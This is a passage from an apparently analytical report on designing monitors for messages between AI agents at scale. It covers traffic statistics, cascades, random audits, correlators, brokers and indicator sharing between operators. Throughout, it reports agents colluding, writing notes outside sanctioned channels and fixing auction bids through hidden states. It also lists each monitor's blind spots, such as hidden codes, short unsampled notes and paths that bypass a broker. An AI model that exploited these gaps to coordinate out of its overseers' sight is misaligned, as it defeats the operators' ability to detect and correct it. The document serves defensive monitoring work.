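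Most published figures on agent traffic come from companies that protect websites, so they count website visits rather than messages between agents. *Only 1 in 500 Visitors Is an AI Agent (So Far)* (Packer, 2026) found that agents made up 0.2% of 9.8 million visitors in the 30 days to 28 November. It counted only assistants that operate a real browser on someone's behalf, such as Meta's Muse. Simpler bots made up 44%. Packer sells the detection service, and the sample came from a few dozen customers who probably signed up because bots were bothering them.

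Much higher figures come from a broader definition of agent traffic. *Content Independence Day, one year on* (Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear) reports, based on Cloudflare data, that "agent traffic" has passed half of all traffic, but it counts all non-human traffic, including crawlers that collect text for search engines and AI training.

Growth rates for agent traffic are high because it started from almost nothing. The security firm HUMAN found that traffic from agents that click links and fill in forms grew by 7,851% in a year, about 80-fold, according to Fortune (2026). *Agents Surf the AI-Written Web* notes that this traffic was still a tiny percentage of the quadrillion interactions HUMAN analysed. In *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta*, Pogorelec (2026) reports that another firm, DataDome, measured a 41.5% rise in the third quarter of 2026, which would amount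 to a fourfold increase if it continued for four quarters.

Growth inside AI companies is probably a better guide to what a monitor has to handle. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes researchers who often run several agent sessions at once. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's daily agent use, valued at list prices, rose from $0 in the first week of January to $601 in mid-August. By then, agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Popular AI (2026), in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day*, points out that this measures running time and not research output, though running time is more relevant to monitoring.

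Agents can now also change more of what other agents read. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a study by Stein of 177,436 agent tools in public repositories. Between November 2024 and February 2026, the share of tools that modify something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65%. Stein counted tools, not how often agents used them.

None of these figures shows how many messages agents send each other, so an operator planning a monitor has to measure that on its own systems.

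### What grows with messages, agents and pairs

Suppose an operator goes from 1,000 agents to 10,000, organised in teams of five, and each agent goes from 100 messages a day to 200.

| Quantity | Before | After | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times |
| Messages a day | 100,000 | 2,000,000 | 20 times |
| Permitted pairs | 2,000 | 20,000 | 10 times |
| Possible pairs | 499,500 | 49,995,000 | 100 times |

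The resources needed to store and read text grow with the number of messages. The number of credentials, behaviour profiles and individual decoys grows with the number of agents. Only the search for unexplained similarity between any two agents grows with the number of possible pairs. Contact rules make most of that search unnecessary, because the number of permitted pairs grows no faster than the number of agents.

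The number of false alarms grows with the number of items the monitor examines. If it judges single messages and its false-positive rate stays the same, this operator gets 20 times as many false alarms. To keep the reviewers' workload constant, the rate would have to fall to a twentieth of its original value. Buying more computers doesn't reduce the number of false alarms, so the reviewers usually become the bottleneck before the hardware does.

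### How network monitoring coped with growth

Network engineers kept up with a thousandfold increase in link speeds partly by recording less and partly by dividing the work.

Routers on busy links often build flow records from a sample, such as one packet in 1,000. Large transfers still show up, since a million-packet download contributes about 1,000 sampled packets. A ten-packet connection has about a 1% chance of appearing at all (1 − 0.999^10). A scanner that sends one packet to each of 10,000 addresses leaves about ten sampled packets, too few to trigger Bro's old 20-address rule. An operator that sampled agent traffic this way would notice agents overloading a service but would probably miss two agents exchanging a short note.

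Independent sampling also leaves most records incomplete, because sensors rarely keep the same events. If two sensors each keep a random 1%, both keep a given event only once in 10,000 times. Duffield and Grossglauser solved this for routers around 2000 with trajectory sampling. Every router applies the same formula to the unchanging parts of a packet and records the packet if the result falls in a chosen range, so all routers pick the same packets. Agent sensors could apply a formula with a secret key to the event identifiers described earlier. The operator would then have complete records of 1% of events, and agents could not predict which ones.

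The Bro cluster, which Vallentin, Sommer and colleagues described in 2007, divides full traffic among many ordinary computers, called workers. A front-end device chooses a worker for each connection using a number computed from the connection's two addresses, so both directions reach the same worker. Each worker runs Bro on its portion, and a manager collects the alerts. The workers have to share some of their tables because a single worker can miss activity that spans many connections. For example, if a scanner tries 20 addresses and the front end spreads them over ten workers, each worker receives about two attempts, too few to trigger an alert.

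A cluster that monitors agents would have the same difficulty, and what each worker can monitor depends heavily on how the traffic is divided. If 100 workers had divided the traffic by agent, each would have monitored about 12 of the 1,200 participants in OpenAI's second message board. Dividing it by file or directory would have let one worker monitor the whole board, but would have scattered each agent's actions over many workers. A sensible arrangement is to send a short record of each event to two workers, one responsible for the agent and one for the resource it accessed.

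Investigators often want the full content of traffic that looked unimportant when it passed, but a busy site cannot keep everything for long. The Time Machine, which Kornexl, Paxson and colleagues presented in 2005, saves space by recording only the beginning of each connection, up to a fixed number of bytes. This works because a few very large connections carry most of the volume. Short connections are kept whole, and the start of a long one is often enough to show what it was for. If 990 connections carry 2 kilobytes each and ten carry 100 megabytes each, a limit of 20 kilobytes reduces the stored data from 1,002 megabytes to about 2.2. The system ran on ordinary hardware, kept hours to days of traffic on disk and helped to analyse a break-in at one of the sites that tested it. An attacker who knows the limit can hide content by sending it later in the connection, after recording has stopped.

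Agent traffic may be less lopsided in some respects. *Verifiable Agentic Traffic Class* (2026) cites a Cisco finding that 9% of agent sessions are upload-heavy, compared with 0.5% of others. But text takes up so little space that most operators can keep all of it. If the 70,000 messages and files on OpenAI's second board had averaged 2 kilobytes (an invented figure), they would have filled 140 megabytes. Activations from just one layer of a mid-sized model take up roughly 2,500 times as much space as the text, because the layer produces about 5,000 numbers per token, or 10 kilobytes at two bytes each. An operator could delete activations after a few days unless an alert concerns them, and keep the text much longer.

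### Five ways to arrange a monitor

An operator can combine these techniques in many ways, but most proposals come down to five designs.

| Design | Main cost | Delay | Blind spot | Who gets the content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model reads everything | Every message, at the reader's price | Until the run ends, or a pause before each action | Links between runs; hidden codes | The reading model |
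| Cascade | A cheap filter on everything, a reader on what passes | Short for the filter, longer for the reader | Whatever the filter drops | The reader, for flagged traffic only |
| Random audits | Set by the operator | Until a guilty message is drawn | Groups that send few messages | The auditor, for a small random share |
| Local sensors and a correlator | Recording locally, summaries centrally | One reporting period | Anything the summaries omit | Each team keeps its own |
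| Broker for permitted messages | Forwarding and checking every message | Added to every message | Unpermitted channels | The broker, unless agents encrypt |

Reading every transcript in full adds relatively little to the cost of a run, because the agent already rereads its own history at every step. Suppose a run has 100 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The agent's model processes 1,000 tokens at the first step, 2,000 at the second, and about 5 million in all. A monitor that reads the finished transcript once processes 100,000. Providers usually discount text that the model has just processed. If that discount is 90%, monitoring with the same model adds about 17% to the cost of the run, and monitoring with a model at a tenth of the price adds 1.7%. For the median OpenAI researcher's $601 a day, that would be about $100 with the same model or $10 with the cheaper one. This estimate leaves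 out the higher price of text that the agent writes, which would make the monitor's share smaller.

Having a model read agents' transcripts adds the same share to the operator's costs however many agents it runs, so an operator that can afford its agents can generally afford this monitoring too. Approving each action in advance costs more, because the monitor has to process the history at every step, as the agent does. If the monitor's model were a tenth of the price of the agent's, this would add roughly 10% to the cost of the run, about six times as much as a single reading at the end would add. The agent would also have to wait for approval at each step.

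### How much a cascade loses

A cascade saves money by running an expensive monitor only on what a cheap filter has flagged. Activation probes are an obvious filter for an operator that runs its own models, because the models already compute the activations. A model with 14 billion parameters performs roughly 14 billion multiplications per token, while a probe on one layer adds about 5,000. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes using probes this way to detect cheating at scale while the agent is still working. OpenAI's cascade also begins with probes.

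Suppose the filter and the reader each catch 80% of the collusive conversations they examine. Together they catch 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. In the running example of a million conversations a day, 20 of them collusive, that is about 13. If the filter passes 1% of innocent conversations and the reader costs $0.10 per conversation, the cost of running the reader falls from $100,000 a day to about $1,000.

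The 64% assumes that the two stages make their mistakes independently. The cascade catches 80% if both stages miss exactly the same conversations, but only 60% if they never miss the same one. Recall is therefore higher when the stages' misses overlap, although the cascade will produce more false alarms if both stages wrongly flag the same innocent conversations.

A loose filter is usually worth the extra cost. If the operator lowers the filter's threshold so that it passes 95% of guilty conversations and 10% of innocent ones to the reader, the reader's bill rises to about $10,000 and recall rises to 76%, or about 15 guilty conversations caught instead of 13. Each extra conversation caught costs about $3,750, far less than the $30,000 of harm assumed earlier. The operator can also use the filter only to decide what the reader sees first. The filter then discards nothing, and the most suspicious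 runs still get attention within minutes.

### What random audits can find

An auditor can keep the workload fixed as traffic grows by reading a random sample of messages. Suppose the sample covers 1% of messages and the auditor recognises half of the incriminating ones in it. Each incriminating message then has a 0.5% chance of exposing the group that sent it, so a group that sends n of them has a 1 − 0.995^n chance of being exposed.

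| Messages the group sends | Chance of at least one hit | Same, if half of all groups are unrecognisable |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 100 | 39% | 32% |
| 1,000 | 99% | 50% |

The figures in the middle column depend on three assumptions: the auditor draws each message independently, every message the group sends is incriminating, and recognising one message doesn't affect the chance of recognising the next. The last assumption is the weakest. If half of all groups write openly and the auditor always recognises their messages, while the other half use a code it never recognises, recall per message is still 50%. But the chance of catching a group never exceeds 50%, no matter how many messages it sends.

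Random audits would have worked very well against a group like the one on OpenAI's second board. The board received 1,188 messages in its first three hours, so under the middle column's assumptions, audits would have had a 99.7% chance of catching at least one of them. Audits also produce fewer false alarms because they cover fewer messages. With 2 million messages a day and a false-positive rate of 1%, an auditor reading 1% of the messages gets 200 false alarms a day, compared with 20,000 from reading them all.

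Auditors can sample whole runs or single messages. An auditor who reads 1% of whole runs has only a 5% chance of opening any run from a group of five agents, though reading one would probably reveal a lot. Sampling single messages covers more groups, but messages are harder to judge out of context. One compromise is to sample single messages and let the auditor open the surrounding run when a message looks odd.

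Audits can also show what a cascade is missing, which no filter can do, because the auditor reads a random sample of the discarded traffic. If the stricter filter above drops four guilty conversations a day and an auditor with 80% recall reads 1% of what it drops, the auditor finds only about one a month. OpenAI lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways it evaluates its monitoring, along with replays of recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming.

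### Summaries and brokers

With local sensors, each team or service keeps its own logs and sends a central correlator a short summary of which agents were in contact, through which channels and how often. GrIDS worked this way in the 1990s. The summaries grow with the number of pairs in contact, not the number of messages. If 20,000 pairs each produce one line an hour, the correlator receives at most 480,000 lines a day, even if agents send ten times as many messages to the same partners.

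AWS advises customers to build something similar, using measurements including response times and how often each workflow runs. It warns that a detector without an established baseline will either raise too many false alarms or miss real problems. It also warns that investigators lose context if they keep alerts about unusual service calls separate from the records of how agents coordinate.

A correlator finds groups of agents that are spread too thinly for any one team to notice. It lacks the text of their messages, so it needs a way to request that text from the team that holds it. A later version of the Time Machine similarly let an IDS retrieve stored traffic that had become interesting. Keeping the text local protects privacy to some extent, although a record of who works with whom can also be sensitive.

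A broker is a gateway that all permitted messages must pass through. It can apply contact rules, put messages into a standard format and hold a message until a check is complete. But if each check takes two seconds, a task that involves 200 messages in sequence takes almost seven minutes longer. A broker is also a single point of failure. In July, heavy agent activity knocked OpenAI's package service offline, and a broker that failed in the same way would either stop every team's work or let messages through unchecked. Several brokers can divide the traffic, as the Bro cluster does, provided that they share information about each agent.

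A broker cannot monitor messages that bypass it. This is a serious weakness, because agents that want to avoid the broker will use some other path. OpenAI's agents had an official collaboration tool and still learned to write notes elsewhere. A broker's effectiveness therefore depends on how well the agents are isolated from other ways to communicate.

### Monitoring loads in practice

The largest published load is from the monitor OpenAI described in March, which read about 130,000 coding trajectories a day if the five-month total was 20 million. It reviewed sessions after they ended, but faster review could eventually let it check actions before agents take them, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. The volume is strong evidence that a model can read everything inside one company. The figures don't include the cost of the reviews, and coding sessions are probably easier to judge than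 security tests.

The load was much smaller in the auction experiments of Kaur and colleagues, whose monitor inspects hidden states that agents pass to each other. In the largest auction, with 100 bidders, it inspected 20 transfers. With 100 × 99 = 9,900 possible sender-receiver pairs, that is a load of 0.202%.

An operator should not expect inspecting so few transfers to be enough. Kaur and colleagues had assigned 20 bidders to a cartel and scheduled which of them would communicate, and the monitor inspected exactly those transfers. In a real auction, the operator would have to find those transfers, which is most of the work. A monitor that inspected 20 of the 9,900 combinations at random would have about a 4% chance of including at least one of the cartel's transfers. The researchers state that they did not test the monitor on a partial sample of transfers.

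The percentage also falls automatically as the auction grows, because the number of possible combinations grows with the square of the number of bidders. With 25 bidders and the same share in the cartel, the monitor inspected four transfers out of 600 combinations, or 0.667%. The work rose fivefold between the two auctions, while the percentage fell by more than two thirds. Comparing the transfers inspected with all the transfers that took place, including innocent ones, would be more informative.

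### Sharing between operators

When colluding agents belong to different companies, each operator has only part of the evidence. But few companies may be involved. *AI agent traffic is now a two-company town* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta and OpenAI sent 89% of the agent requests that HUMAN observed in October. An agreement among a handful of operators could therefore cover most of the consumer agents that visit websites, though the figure is weak evidence about agents that businesses run for themselves.

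Operators can most easily share indicators, which are details that identify known misconduct, such as the address of a message board, a label that agents put on their posts, the fingerprint of a file, or a stolen credential that has since been cancelled. They can also share summaries of contact between their agents. Full transcripts are probably too sensitive to exchange except after a serious incident.

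Even a list of indicators can reveal which customers or systems are in trouble. Companies sometimes replace each item with a hash, a scrambled code that always comes out the same for the same input. This gives little protection to items that are easy to guess. The older type of internet address has only about 4.3 billion possible values, so anyone can hash them all and look up the answers. Private set intersection does better. Two companies can use it to find the items that are on both their lists without showing each other the rest:

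1. Each company converts its items to numbers with a public formula and raises each number x to a secret power. Company A computes x^a and company B computes x^b, in a form of arithmetic where nobody can feasibly work out the power from the result.
2. They exchange the lists, and each raises the numbers it received to its own secret power.
3. They compare the results. Since (x^a)^b = (x^b)^a, an item that was on both lists gives the same number.

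A company could still test guesses by adding them to its own list, so participants need to limit list length. The method also finds only exact matches, so it would miss a reworded message.

This approach would have suited the July incident, because the address Hugging Face's investigators found belonged to OpenAI. A routine comparison might have connected the two companies before 20 July, depending on when Hugging Face found the address.

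Security teams have long shared indicators, with mixed results. US banks set up a centre for exchanging warnings in 1999, and other industries followed. A 2015 US law protected companies from some legal liability when they shared indicators, if they removed personal information unrelated to the threat. The government's automated exchange never became the central channel its designers had hoped for. In 2024, the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported that the number of indicators shared through the exchange had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because one large federal participant had stopped contributing.

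Shared indicators have also varied in quality. Bouwman and colleagues compared two leading paid threat-intelligence services in 2020 and found almost no overlap between their indicators, even for attackers that both services tracked. Either each service saw only a small part of the activity, or many indicators were of little use. Sharing among agent operators will probably work best during live incidents, when a company needs to know quickly whose agents are on its systems. A permanent list of suspicious phrases would go out of date as soon as agents changed their wording.

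### Which design suits which setting

The best design depends mainly on who controls the agents. The ranking below is a judgement based on the evidence so far, because nobody has tested all five designs on the same traffic.

| Rank | One laboratory | A company using outside agents | An open marketplace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model reads everything | Broker | Broker |
| 2 | Correlator | Correlator | Correlator |
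| 3 | Random audits | Cascade | Random audits |
| 4 | Cascade | Random audits | Cascade |
| 5 | Broker | Model reads everything | Model reads everything |

A laboratory that runs its own models should have a model read every run, in an order set by probes, because the laboratory has the agents' written reasoning and the cost of reading it stays a fixed share of the cost of running the agents. The correlator comes next because a model that reads one run at a time may miss that 50 runs use the same directory. People should then audit random runs to check for what both have missed. If runs are too numerous to read, as some training runs may be, the laboratory can fall back on a cascade that discards traffic. The broker comes last because the laboratory already logs its official collaboration tool, and its agents have used other paths.

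A company that brings in outside agents usually cannot see their reasoning or activations, but it can require them to send every message and tool call through its broker. The broker is then its main source of plain text, which the correlator can combine with logs from the company's own services. A cascade at the broker limits how much customer data reaches a second model. Having a model read everything removes that limit, so this option ranks last, though a small company with little traffic and few secrets could reasonably rank it first.

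An open marketplace is the hardest setting to monitor. It can require a broker for business on the platform, but sellers can collude elsewhere, and rigging an auction takes only a few bits of hidden information. Reading more text would therefore add little. A correlator that compares bids and prices over thousands of auctions is more likely to detect a cartel, because a cartel has to affect prices to profit.

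Prevention might also help the marketplace more than detection. In the auctions of Kaur and colleagues, one general instruction to all bidders reduced the share of suspiciously low cartel bids by 29.5 percentage points, without identifying the cartel. Instructions aimed only at chosen colluders reduced it by 2 points. Each result averages eight small simulations with one small model, so the size of the effect is very uncertain, but stating the rules to every agent takes almost no effort.
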